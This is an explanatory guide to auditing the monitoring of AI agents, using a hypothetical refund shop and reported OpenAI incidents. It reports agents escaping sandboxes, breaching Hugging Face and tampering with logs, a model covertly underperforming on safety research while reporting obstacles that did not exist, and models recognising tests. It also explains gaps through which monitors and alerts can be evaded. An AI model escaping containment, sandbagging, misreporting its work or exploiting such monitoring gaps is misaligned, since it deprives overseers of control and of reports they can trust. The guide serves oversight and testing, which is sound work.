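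For R3, she invents a customer and sends the made-up details from an agent's mail account to a mailbox she controls that isn't on the permitted list. She checks the employee's phone and also the mailbox, because the filter should have blocked the message. She doesn't need to send forbidden data to a listed courier, since the paper review has already shown that no monitor reads the contents.

R4 takes more work to test. With 1,000 refunds a day, of which 10 are bad, she has to add about 42 bad ones a day to bring the share to 5% (52 out of 1,042). She should send them at random times to at least 14 accounts so that they don't break R2 as well. At 50 euros each, about 2,100 euros a day would circulate between the shop's own accounts. She stops when the alert reaches the manager or after five days, which is R4's time to harm.

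A planted violation can also fail to resemble a real one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that as models become more capable, they get better at spotting synthetic data, inconsistent responses from tools and obstacles that seem designed as a test. OpenAI found that models with a strong tendency to "metagame", roughly to reason about what a test is for, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. The tests still had some value, because models that did better in them tended to do better in real use.

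That research concerns the models being tested, which matters when an auditor needs a real agent to commit the violation. An AI monitor might have the same problem and dismiss a refund to "Jane Sample, 1 Example Street" as harmless. Giving the invented customer a plausible name and a few months of ordinary purchases makes that less likely.

### Four ways to test the monitoring

Planted violations are one of several methods, each of which can miss faults that another would find.

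| Method | What it can show | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted violation | Whether an alert gets from the agent's action to a person's phone, and how long it takes | Hours of preparation for each violation, and days for a rate | Violations that nobody thought to plant, and people or agents who try to avoid detection |
| Replay | Whether today's monitoring would flag a past incident, and at what point | Low, if the shop kept complete records | New kinds of violation, and usually the collection of evidence and the delivery of the alert |
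| Security attack simulation | Whether a determined opponent can avoid the alerts | High, because it takes skilled people or capable models | Accidental violations, and attacks beyond the testers' skill |
| Fault injection | Whether the monitoring still works, or someone learns that it doesn't, when a part breaks | Moderate, but real violations may go unnoticed during the test | Violations that the monitoring misses even when every part works |

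In a security attack simulation, the testers get a goal instead of a script. The shop might ask them to get 2,000 euros out of the refund system without raising an alert. They could try many small refunds to many accounts. This may break no rule, which would expose a gap in the specification. If the testers succeed, the shop learns of a specific weakness, but a failure may mean either that the monitoring is good or that the testers were poor.

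AI models can now do some of the work of planting violations. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they are not supposed to contact. OpenAI presents this mainly as a test of containment. An auditor checking whether alerts come in time would also want to know when each attempt started and when the resulting alert came, including for attempts that containment stopped.

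The company's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident also mentions automated probers, which regularly test whether controls work as intended. The shop could build a simple one with a script that plants an unapproved refund every night. This would have exposed the fault in R1 on the first night. But staff would soon recognise a refund that comes at the same time every night, so a prober is better for testing software than for testing people.

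Fault injection comes from functional safety, where engineers following ISO 26262 deliberately cause faults in a car's electronics, for example by disconnecting a sensor, and check that the car reaches a safe state within the fault tolerant time interval. Mirto and colleagues list it separately among the classical methods because it covers both how components interact and the conditions they operate in. In the shop, the auditor could stop the payment system from publishing its number and then plant a refund. A rule that alerts only when the number is above zero would miss the refund, because there is no number to check. While the feed is down, someone has to check the real refunds by hand.

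### Replaying records at the right speed

A replay runs the records of a past incident through the current monitoring. Suppose fraudsters tricked the agents into 30 refunds last January, before R2 had a monitor. The shop can run those records through today's rolling count and see which refund would have triggered the alert. Real incidents contain odd details that testers are unlikely to think of, and the shop can repeat the replay with little effort whenever it changes a rule.

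The replay has to give the monitor each record at the point in the timeline when it would have arrived in January. If an agent issued a refund at 14:00 and the warehouse record arrived at 2:00 the next morning, nobody could have judged the refund for 12 hours. A replay that loads both files at once would flag it immediately. The shop therefore needs to know when each record arrived as well as when the event it describes took place.

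Replay speed can also affect whether the alert fires. If the shop runs ten hours of records in one hour, an unapproved refund that spent four minutes in the first queue will appear there for only 24 seconds. Prometheus collects the number once a minute, so it may miss the refund. A five-minute wait in the rule would cover 50 minutes of the incident.

Some replays measure only detection. OpenAI tested its "auto-review" model, which checks an agent's riskier actions before they take place, on recordings from the Hugging Face incident. According to the August report, the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording tested. These experiments, which OpenAI called preliminary, suggest that a check before each action could have blocked much of the harm, but they don't show how soon a person would have heard about it.

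A replay can't show what would have happened after the alert. The January fraudsters carry on in the recording even if the employee would have paused the agents after the fourth refund. After a real pause, the fraudsters might have stopped or tried something the monitor doesn't catch.

### OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident

In October 2026, OpenAI reported a replay that did measure time, in which it ran its agents' recorded behaviour through its expanded monitoring. Diario TI and Business Today reported that, in the replay, the security team received an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, the isolated environment in which they ran, and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face's systems. The August report had stated, less precisely, that the monitoring deployed by then would have paged the team "more than a day" before the breach.

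If these figures are right, the team had 30 hours left, so it could have responded a whole night late and still stopped the agents. But a timely alert does not help if people then let the activity continue, as OpenAI's on-call staff did after an earlier alert in June.

OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises studying the incident itself. The two organisations tested only the version of the monitoring from before the expansion. An outside check of the replay would need the recordings, the exact version of the monitors and the time of each alert.

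OpenAI also built the expanded monitoring with knowledge of the incident. In August, the company wrote that it had become better at finding this kind of behaviour in past runs "with the benefit of hindsight". The new monitors should at least catch the incident that prompted them, so a fairer replay would use one that the people who built them hadn't seen. A comparison of models as monitors had a similar problem. Diario TI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than two other versions of GPT-5.6, but OpenAI acknowledges that part of the advantage came from instructions tuned for Sol.

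Which incident is replayed also matters. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the Hugging Face incident as the most severe activity of this kind that the company has identified. A single agent that escapes for ten minutes might leave much less evidence.

Some of the agents tried to tamper with their records, which could have spoiled the recording, but OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs that its monitors read.

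### When did the agents leave the sandbox?

The figure of 30 minutes depends on which event counts as leaving the sandbox. According to the table of events in the August report, the first successful access to the outside internet after OpenAI rebuilt a service that agents had compromised came at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. Other agents had reached the internet as early as May. An agent first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, 76.5 hours after the 8 July access.

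An alert 30 minutes after that access would have come 76 hours before the breach. "More than 30 hours" would be true of that gap but would greatly understate it, so the replay may count from a later event, possibly the night of 9 July, when, according to the report, an agent got past network controls that had initially stopped it.

The end point is uncertain too, because "breach" could mean the first disclosure of data or the first command that an agent ran on Hugging Face's servers. The following table shows the latest time at which an alert could have come 30 hours before each event, and how long after the first outside access that would have been:

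| Event counted as the breach | 30 hours earlier | Time since the access on 8 July |
|---|---|---|
| First disclosure of internal data, 11 July, 04:38 | 9 July, 22:38 | 46.5 hours |
| First command on a server, 11 July, 16:07 | 10 July, 10:07 | 58 hours |

The published figures are therefore compatible with an alert latency of either 30 minutes or about two days, depending on which event counts as the onset. An auditor would choose the first internet access, because the sandbox existed to keep the agents off the internet, though OpenAI could argue that an agent which fetches a web page from inside the sandbox hasn't left it.

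The difference hardly matters for this breach, because the team would have had more than 30 hours either way. It would matter in a faster incident. Once the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, they gained administrator access to several of its server clusters in less than 13 hours. If next time they need only a few hours to get from the first outside access to the breach, an alert triggered only by a later step could come too late.

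### The live case in September

In September, a model in an OpenAI training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. According to Business Today, OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. Diario TI reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its frontier models while it strengthened the containment.

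This incident is better evidence than the replay that the whole chain can work. Signs of the violation arrived at their normal speed, the alert reached someone who was doing other work, and nobody could have tuned the monitors to the incident beforehand. But it shows less about other kinds of violation, because it resembled the July incident. In both, a model got onto the internet from a closed environment.

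The September case is also a single success, and it came to light because the monitoring worked. If another model had escaped without an alert, OpenAI might not know about it or have a detection time to publish. The 18 minutes end when the review began, before anyone had completed an intervention, so they are shorter than the alert latency and response time combined.

The escape also happened in frontier training, where, unlike in evaluations, an alert can page people at any hour. OpenAI could test its monitoring of evaluations by having a test agent in one of them contact a company-controlled outside website late on a Saturday, and recording when the alert reaches someone.

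## What the test results prove

After the shop removed the five-minute wait, the auditor planted the unapproved refund again, and the alert arrived. But the shop claims that a certain share of cases get timely alerts, and one test can't confirm that share, because monitoring that fails half the time would also pass a single test half the time. The auditor has to repeat the test, and she should decide how many times before she starts.

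### How many tests are enough

A test passes if the alert arrives by its deadline and fails otherwise. This scoring ignores how early or late each alert came, but the auditor doesn't have to assume anything about how the delays are distributed.

Suppose p is the true share of violations that produce a timely alert. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n of them pass is pⁿ. To support a claim of "at least 95%", the auditor asks how often monitoring that only just falls short of 95% would pass every test by luck. She chooses n so that this happens at most 5% of the time:

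0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

If the monitoring raises exactly 95% of alerts in time, its chance of passing every test is 5.1% with 58 tests and 4.8% with 59. So 59 tests without a failure support the claim "at least 95% in time" at 95% confidence. This means that monitoring that raises fewer than 95% of alerts in time has less than a 5% chance of passing all 59 tests, not that the claim has a 95% probability of being true.

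Manufacturers have long used the same calculation for parts that either work or don't. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, calls it the success run theorem and also gives 59. To make the stronger claim of "at least 99%", the auditor needs 299 tests, which Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* rounds to 300 for mental arithmetic. For 99.9%, the documentation for the Python library *reliability* gives 2,995, so the shop would have to plant about eight refunds a day for a year.

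Whether the extra tests seem worthwhile depends partly on whether the result is stated as a reliability estimate or a failure rate. In Electronics Cooling's *Statistics Corner A Failure to Fail* (2025), some electronic components passed a heat test in samples of 25 and others in samples of 150. The article says the larger samples didn't raise the reliability estimate "by a huge degree". But at the article's 90% confidence level, the formula above gives a highest plausible failure rate of about 9% after 25 clean tests and 1.5% after 150, a difference that would matter to a manager who pays for every missed refund.

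### When a test fails

The rule of 59 applies only if nothing fails. If one test in 59 fails, the auditor can still work out what the results support. She looks for the value of p at which 59 tests would produce no more than one failure only 5% of the time:

p⁵⁹ + 59 × p⁵⁸ × (1 − p) = 0.05

The first term is the chance of no failures and the second is the chance of exactly one. The answer is about 0.92, so the results support "at least 92%" but don't demonstrate the shop's 95%.

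After one failure in 59 tests, the auditor could still claim "at least 95%" by lowering the confidence level to 80%, but Accendo Reliability, a website for reliability engineers, calls changing the confidence after a failure poor practice. She could also run 34 more tests and claim that she had always meant to allow one failure in 93. Monitoring with a true share of 95% would then have two chances to pass, and would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

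Allowing one failure is perfectly legitimate if the plan says so from the start. STAT T&E COE (2013), a guide to reliability testing for US defence programmes, describes such a plan for an imaginary drone that should fly 100 hours between failures on average. The testers fly it for 300 hours and accept at most one failure, at 80% confidence. For alerts, at 95% confidence, the numbers of tests are:

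| Claim | No failures allowed | One failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% in time | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% in time | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% in time | 299 | 473 |

The longer plans are less likely to fail good monitoring. If 99% of alerts come in time, the shop still has a 45% chance of failing the 59-test plan, because that plan allows no failures. With 93 tests and one failure allowed, the chance drops to 24%. The auditor has to weigh this against the work of planting 34 more refunds.

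Sometimes one failed test is enough to prove a fault without any statistics. R1's first test failed because the payment system reported each refund for four minutes and the alert rule waited five, so no refund on its own could have raised an alert. Once the shop fixes a fault like this, the count of tests restarts from zero because the earlier tests were of a different setup. The auditor still reports the old failure, since real refunds may have gone unnoticed before the fix.

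### Missing alerts in the delay statistics

The shop can't tell from a pass or fail whether its alerts are getting slower, so the auditor should also report the delays. It is hard to decide how to handle alerts that never came.

Suppose the shop now sends R2's alerts to the employee on shift, with a deadline of ten minutes, and the auditor plants the four-refund pattern 40 times. If no alert comes, the payments team cancels the fourth refund after 25 minutes and the test ends. The alert arrives after two minutes in 30 tests and after six minutes in three. Three tests reach 25 minutes without an alert. The other four end without an alert after three minutes, because the colleague in payments was called to a meeting and cancelled the refunds early.

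| Statistic | The 33 alerts that arrived | All 40 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mean delay | 2.4 minutes | Unknown |
| 95th percentile | 6 minutes | More than 25 minutes |
| Share within ten minutes | 100% | About 87.5% |

A report based on the first column would make R2 look excellent, because it leaves out every test without an alert.

Statisticians call the seven tests without an alert censored observations. The auditor knows only that the delay was longer than three minutes in four of them and longer than 25 minutes in the other three. Treating a missing alert as an infinite delay works well when every test runs past its deadline. Here it would unfairly count against the monitoring in the four tests that ended early, because some of them might have produced an alert at six minutes if they had continued.

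The Kaplan–Meier method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, uses each test for as long as it ran. Whenever alerts arrive, it multiplies the share still waiting by 1 − d/n, where d is the number of alerts at that moment and n the number of tests still running just before it. At two minutes, 30 of 40 tests produce an alert. The four short tests then leave the count, so six are still running when three alerts arrive at six minutes:

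(1 − 30/40) × (1 − 3/6) = 0.125

An estimated 12.5% of violations have no alert by the ten-minute deadline. Excluding the four short tests would have given 8.3% (3 of 36), and counting them as missed would have given 17.5% (7 of 40). The share without an alert is still above 5% at 25 minutes, so the 95th percentile of alert times must be later than that.

The method assumes that the tests that ended early would have gone like the others. That is reasonable here because the meeting had nothing to do with the alerts. If the colleague had cancelled because the monitoring seemed not to be working that afternoon, the true share of missing alerts would be higher than the estimate. A test that ended before its deadline has no result for the pass-or-fail count, so the auditor has to run it again.

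### Tests that are too much alike

The formula pⁿ assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the auditor uses a script to issue 59 refunds of 620 euros to one kind of customer in a single afternoon. The same software handles every refund in the same way, with the same person on duty and the same load on the network. If the first alert arrives, the other 58 almost certainly will too, so the auditor learns little more than she would from one test.

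Tests run close together can hide a fault. Before the shop removed the five-minute wait, an unapproved refund on its own did not raise R1's alert, but refunds planted a minute apart would have.

Survey statisticians have a rough correction for samples that come in batches. If n tests come in batches of m, they are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ measures how strongly the results within a batch go together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. With 60 tests in six batches of ten and ρ = 0.5, the result is about 11. Eleven clean tests support only "at least 76%", not 95%. The auditor rarely knows ρ, so it is better to avoid batches. She can draw the test times at random from several weeks and vary the amounts, products, customers and agents. A script that plants the same refund every night at two will reach 59 tests in two months,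 but they are all evidence about that refund at that hour.

Separate results are also needed for each kind of violation and each part of the week. Suppose 10% of unapproved refunds happen at night, and a third of the night alerts come too late. If all the daytime alerts are in time, about 97% of alerts are in time overall. The shop can truthfully claim "at least 95%", even though anyone who has noticed the delays at night can exploit them.

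If the auditor ran 50 of her 59 tests by day and nine at night, the night tests support only a claim of "at least 72%", even if none failed. To show at least 95% for day and night separately, she needs 59 clean tests of each, or 472 tests for four kinds of violation. This is impractical for R4 alone, because each test can take up to five days and 59 could take most of a year. Five clean tests of R4 support no more than "at least 55%". She can add replays to check the software more often, but the report should give the number of live tests and the percentage they support, even if that figure is low.

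### Estimating misses in real traffic

Planted violations show how the monitoring handles cases the auditor invented. To find out how many real violations it misses, someone has to review activity for which it raised no alert.

The most direct way to find a monitor's misses is to check a random sample of what it passed. OpenAI does this for the first layer of its monitoring, the small detectors that read a model's internal activity. According to Diario TI, OpenAI sends a random 5% of the traffic these detectors don't flag to the next layer, because it is still evaluating whether they can recognise unknown forms of misalignment. That description doesn't include the monitors' detection rates, so outsiders can't tell how many misses the sample has found.

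The shop could do the same with the AI reviewer that checks its refunds for R4. Suppose the reviewer correctly flags 240 bad refunds in a month. An employee checks a random 5% of the refunds it passed, about 1,500, and finds three that broke the policy. Each refund in the sample represents 20, so the reviewer probably missed about 60. It would then have caught 240 of 300 bad refunds, or 80%.

The sample contained only three bad refunds, though, and another might easily have contained one or seven. The 95% interval for the number of missed refunds is about 12 to 175, so the reviewer's true detection rate could be between 58% and 95%. If the shop checked 20% of the passed refunds and found 12 bad ones, the estimate would still be 60, but the interval would narrow to roughly 31 to 105.

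If a 5% sample contains no missed violations, there may still be some outside it. Each missed violation has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all n of them are left out is 0.95ⁿ. Finding none therefore rules out 59 or more misses at 95% confidence, but it doesn't rule out 40.

The estimate also depends on who checks the sample. If the member of staff recognises only 60% of the bad refunds, the three she found suggest that the sample contained five, and the estimated total rises to 100. In OpenAI's system, another AI model checks the sample first, and it may share some of the detectors' blind spots. NDTV Profit reports that frontier training runs and internal coding traffic skip the detectors, so this sample excludes both, and finding misses there would require a sample of what the second layer passed.

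The sample also misses traffic that never reached the monitor. According to Diario TI, METR and Redwood Research found that about 10% of the coding traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July 2026. The auditor should therefore draw the sample from the payment log, not from the monitor's list of refunds it has read.

A second method, capture–recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, researchers catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The shop already has two catches if its staff report bad refunds independently of the monitor. Suppose that in five days the monitor finds 40 bad refunds and staff report 25, with 20 on both lists. The monitor found 20 of the 25 that staff knew about, or 80%. If it found 80% of all bad refunds, then its 40 imply a total of

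40 × 25 / 20 = 50

Together the lists contain 45 different refunds, so about five are on neither. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be anything from 45 to about 56.

The calculation works only if being on one list makes a refund no more or less likely to be on the other, but a monitor and a human tend to catch the same obvious cases. Suppose there were 100 bad refunds, half of them crude and half clever. The monitor flags 40 of the 50 crude ones, staff report 25 of them, 20 are on both lists, and none of the clever ones are on either. The formula gives 50, which counts all the crude refunds but none of the clever ones. The estimate is also too low if employees file reports because they have just read an alert, since that puts those cases on both lists.

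Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If employees don't report refunds that already have an alert, the overlap shrinks. Suppose they leave out half of the 20 shared cases. Staff reports fall to 15, the overlap falls to ten, and the estimate rises to 40 × 15 / 10 = 60. Before using the staff list, the auditor should ask how employees decide what to report. More often, both sources mostly catch the obvious cases, and she can then treat the result as a rough minimum.

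### Unforeseen violations and systems that notice a test

These figures cover only the kinds of violation that someone looked for. The 59 tests of R1 support a claim about unapproved refunds, but they don't show whether the agent will start giving customers false legal advice. A member of staff checking refunds against the policy wouldn't notice that either. Hannah Sheahan of OpenAI argues that some failures appear only when people use a model in the full range of real situations, however much testing came before. Sheahan therefore looks for signs of trouble in how users respond to the model (*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, 2026). The shop could check its complaints for such signs and add any new kinds of violation to its list.

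Monitors that work well on other things can still miss a violation, as a recent case at OpenAI shows. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the newsletter author thezvi, quotes the company's account. Researchers noticed that when Astra worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions, the monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment, and the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do poor work. In a later evaluation with matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the hidden criteria when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when described as work on capabilities. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the model was doing this strategically. For an auditor, the motive matters less than the fact that the problem was found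 by people who knew what good work looked like.

The system may also behave differently during a test. This hardly affects R1, where a script issues the planted refund, but it can distort any test that needs a real agent. Suppose an agent states its plan in its reasoning, which the monitor reads, only when it recognises a test. The monitor will then do better in the test than in the shop, and more tests of the same kind will make the auditor more confident in the wrong figure.

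Current models are good at recognising tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that when researchers asked a model whether it was being tested, it recognised standard safety tests 98.9% to 100% of the time. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a stress test with OpenAI, and its *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) acknowledges that the ability to recognise tests complicated the results.

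One remedy is to build tests from real work. OpenAI's researchers took about 1.3 million real conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write a replacement. When a problem became significantly more or less common between versions, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests. For one model, the researchers also fixed their predictions before they could see the real data, just as an auditor should fix the number of tests in advance. But The Decoder's figures concern how often models misbehave, not how often a monitor detects it. The shop could use the method to collect realistic violations by a new version of its agents, then check whether the monitor flags them.

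It isn't yet clear how large these effects are for monitoring in general. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their "efficacy and limits are poorly understood". An auditor who can't measure an effect should name it in the report instead of guessing how much to adjust the percentage.

### An audit finding for R1

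A finding should show the manager what the shop required, what happened, why it happened and what the consequences could be. "The monitoring of R1 is effective" does none of this. The auditor also should not write that 100% of alerts arrive in time just because all 59 in the test did.

In the example below, the manager has set the required share at 95%, separately for office hours and for nights and weekends. The auditor planned 59 tests for each of these two periods, with no failures allowed.

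> Under R1, the shop requires that when an agent issues a refund above 500 euros without approval, an alert reaches the employee on shift within 12 minutes in at least 95% of cases, measured separately for office hours and for nights and weekends. Until 15 April, a single unapproved refund raised no alert, because the payment system reported it for four minutes and the alert rule waited five. The shop has since removed the wait, but unapproved refunds from before that date may have gone unnoticed. Between 20 April and 14 June, the auditor planted 118 single refunds at random times, at least an hour apart. During office hours, all 59 alerts arrived in time, the slowest after 2 minutes and 41 seconds, which supports the requirement at 95% confidence. At nights and weekends, 58 of 59 alerts arrived in time, which supports a rate of only 92% at the same confidence. The shop has therefore not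 shown that it meets the requirement in those hours, when as many as 8 in 100 unapproved refunds could go without a timely alert, at a cost of more than 500 euros each. The missing alert went to an employee who had swapped her Saturday shift, because nobody had updated the pager schedule. The design review also found that a second refund within four minutes of the first may raise no alert of its own. The tests did not cover this case, or agents that try to avoid detection. By 31 July, the head of payments should connect the pager schedule to the staff rota, give every unapproved refund its own alert, and compare last year's payouts with the approval log. Because these changes affect the whole alert route, the auditor will then repeat both series, with 93 refunds in each and one failure allowed.

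## Testing whether people notice and act in time

In the auditor's test of R1, 117 of the 118 alerts reached the employee's phone before the deadline, but the employee still has to act on an alert to cancel a refund. The deadline assumes that the employee decides within 12 minutes and that cancelling takes one more minute. The only evidence for those figures so far is the shop's pager log, so the auditor now has to test whether people act that quickly.

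### Timing a response

For each alert, the auditor records when it reached the phone, when the employee acknowledged it, when she made a decision and when the intervention was complete. The pager records the first two. The decision time has to be recorded separately, for example by having the employee press a "cancel" or "leave" button. The completion time should come from the payment log, because a payout can still go through after an employee presses "cancel".

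Suppose an agent issues an unapproved refund at 3:10 on a Sunday morning:

| Time | What happens | Minutes since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 3:12 | The alert reaches the employee's phone | 0 |
| 3:13 | She acknowledges it | 1 |
| 3:19 | She has logged in and opened the order | 7 |
| 3:27 | She decides that the refund is improper | 15 |
| 3:31 | The payment system confirms the cancellation | 19 |

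She stopped the 3:40 payout only because the alert came ten minutes before it was due. An alert at 3:22 would still have counted as on time, but the same response would then have ended a minute after the payout. The auditor therefore records that the intervention succeeded and that the response took six minutes too long.

The employee spent ten of the 19 minutes logging in and cancelling. A link in the alert that opens the order, with a cancel button next to it, might save most of that time, but training the employee to judge refunds faster wouldn't.

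A quick response is useful only if the decision is right. OpenAI's staff dismissed a genuine alert on 27 June 2026, and acknowledging it quickly would not have helped. Staff can also make the opposite mistake and cancel legitimate refunds. If a test contained only violations, an employee who cancelled every refund within a minute would get a perfect score. The auditor should therefore include some refunds that look unapproved but aren't, for example because a manager recorded the approval under the wrong order number.

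Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. So for R1, the main result should be the share of planted refunds that staff cancelled before the payout, along with the share of legitimate refunds they cancelled by mistake.

### Why drills should be unannounced

The 118 planted refunds are poor evidence of how quickly people respond to real alerts. The auditor planted about two a day for eight weeks, so staff would soon have learned that an alert about an unapproved refund was probably a test. That may change how quickly someone gets up at night to respond, though not how quickly the software delivers the alert. An employee who looks for the customer's conversation with the agent may also guess that the refund is a test, because the script issued the refunds without creating any conversations.

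Research on automated driving suggests that people respond considerably faster when they have practised and when they expect to be called on. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take back control after the car asked them to or a hazard appeared. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment than the first. Those who could anticipate the request were about half a second faster, although that result rests on five studies at most.

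Each employee's first drill is the most informative, and later ones should be months apart, so there will be few results. If six employees do two drills each and all 12 succeed, the auditor can claim only that the success rate is at least 77%, at 95% confidence, even assuming the drills are independent. The pager log contains many more responses, but mostly to routine alerts. The auditor needs both the drill results and the log, and should report them separately.

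The drills should also cover inconvenient moments. In the driving studies, people holding a device took 1.33 seconds longer to respond, a large delay given that the average was under three seconds. Drivers also took about 1.4 seconds longer to respond to purely visual requests than to requests with a sound or vibration, though few studies tested this. The shop should run one drill at three in the morning, one during the January sales, one at a shift change and one when the employee already has several alerts open.

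People also take longer to respond when they have more time. When the experimenters allowed more time before the car reached its limit, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average. Some slow responses in the pager log may therefore only mean that the alert didn't look urgent. The shop could put the payout time in the message ("money leaves at 3:40") and then measure response times again.

Drivers' response times don't apply to the shop. A driver who sees a hazard has to brake or steer, whereas someone overseeing an agent may have to read a long transcript before she knows whether anything is wrong. In the failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the typical gap between the original error and the visible symptom was about two-thirds of the run. If the symptom triggers the alert in a 100-step run, the overseer may have to go back about 67 steps to find the cause.

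Even among driving experiments, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, also warn that individual drivers can be much slower than these means, and that the analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well.

### Why people miss rare events

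Drills and pager logs show how long a response takes, but an employee may also look at a violation and fail to recognise it, which is more likely when violations are rare.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools among pictures of semi-transparent objects. Each display stayed on the screen until the person answered, so nobody ran out of time. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They almost never reported a tool that wasn't there.

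One objection is that people in such experiments get used to pressing "no" and press it too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people correct their last answer and found that this prevented many of the misses. But experts also miss rare targets in their ordinary work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a session where half the scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in their normal work than in that session.

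An auditor can copy that design by planting a set of violations during ordinary shifts and later showing staff the same cases in an announced session, mixed with an equal number of legitimate refunds. If staff recognise nearly all the violations in the session but not on shift, they know the rules, and the problem is more likely to be attention or workload. If they miss the violations in both settings, they need training or better information.

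People are also more likely to miss the kinds of targets they rarely see. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The shop's employee may therefore be good at spotting improper refunds, which she sees every week, but overlook the first leak of customer data in two years.

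Researchers disagree on the cause. Fleck and Mitroff's result points to hasty answers. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and blamed wandering attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. A button that lets the employee reopen an alert she has just dismissed would help with haste, and shorter shifts might help with wandering attention. The shop can reasonably try both, since neither costs much.

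These percentages don't apply directly to the refund agents, because reading an alert is different from searching a picture. The research is still a good reason for the shop to have software search the conversations instead of asking someone to watch them all. But the effect could still apply to the person who reads the alerts, because if nearly all of them turn out to be harmless, the genuine ones are the rare targets.

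### Fictional threats in airport screening

Real bombs are rare, so airports show screeners false ones. In threat image projection, software inserts a recorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener gives an answer and then learns that the threat was fictional. The airport records each screener's hit rate, the share of these images that the screener detects. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. Following an EU rule, many airports require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

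This planted violation tests a person instead of a monitor, and it works only if it looks real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images. The screeners judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Screeners who learn to spot the flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons. The share was only 8% for images of threats inside bags rather than loose in a tray, so the problem depends heavily on how the designers place the threat. A drill for R1 will look real to the shop's staff only if it uses an agent and a conversation instead of a script.

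Planted cases might also improve performance. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and gave feedback after each of these, the students found more of the Ts in the original displays, with no significant increase in false alarms. In earlier research, making people wait before answering had not stopped them from missing rare targets, so a "dismiss" button that stays grey for ten seconds probably won't help a shop much.

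Two details limit how much a shop can expect to gain. One display in six was planted, far more than any workplace would accept. The benefit also depended on the planted target resembling the real one, so drills with unapproved refunds probably won't make staff better at spotting leaked data. Other results are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven attempted remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did no better than having two people read each scan. The shop should therefore plant violations mainly to measure performance and not count on them to improve it.

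Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend planting known errors in an agent's work to check whether its overseer catches them. An overseer who misses one can be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also suggest tracking how long reviews take, because a reviewer who approves as often as before but in less time may have stopped reading. They admit that this is workplace surveillance and that a company could misuse the data to rate its employees. If staff fear that, they have a reason to warn each other about planted errors, which would make the results worthless. The company should tell staff in advance that it will plant errors, though not when, and how it will use the results.

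### When the alerts fill the shift

A drill with a single alert can't show what happens when several arrive together. Suppose agents issue three unapproved refunds at 14:00, and all three alerts arrive by 14:02:30. The employee needs 12 minutes to judge each refund and one minute to cancel it. She cancels the first by 14:15:30 and the second by 14:28:30. Although every alert met its deadline, the money from the third refund leaves at 14:30, before she can decide whether to cancel it.

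The same thing happens more slowly over a whole shift. If 40 alerts arrive in eight hours and each takes 12 minutes, they need

40 × 12 = 480 minutes

which is the entire shift, without a break. An employee can't catch up after a busy half hour, because she has no slack in which to do it.

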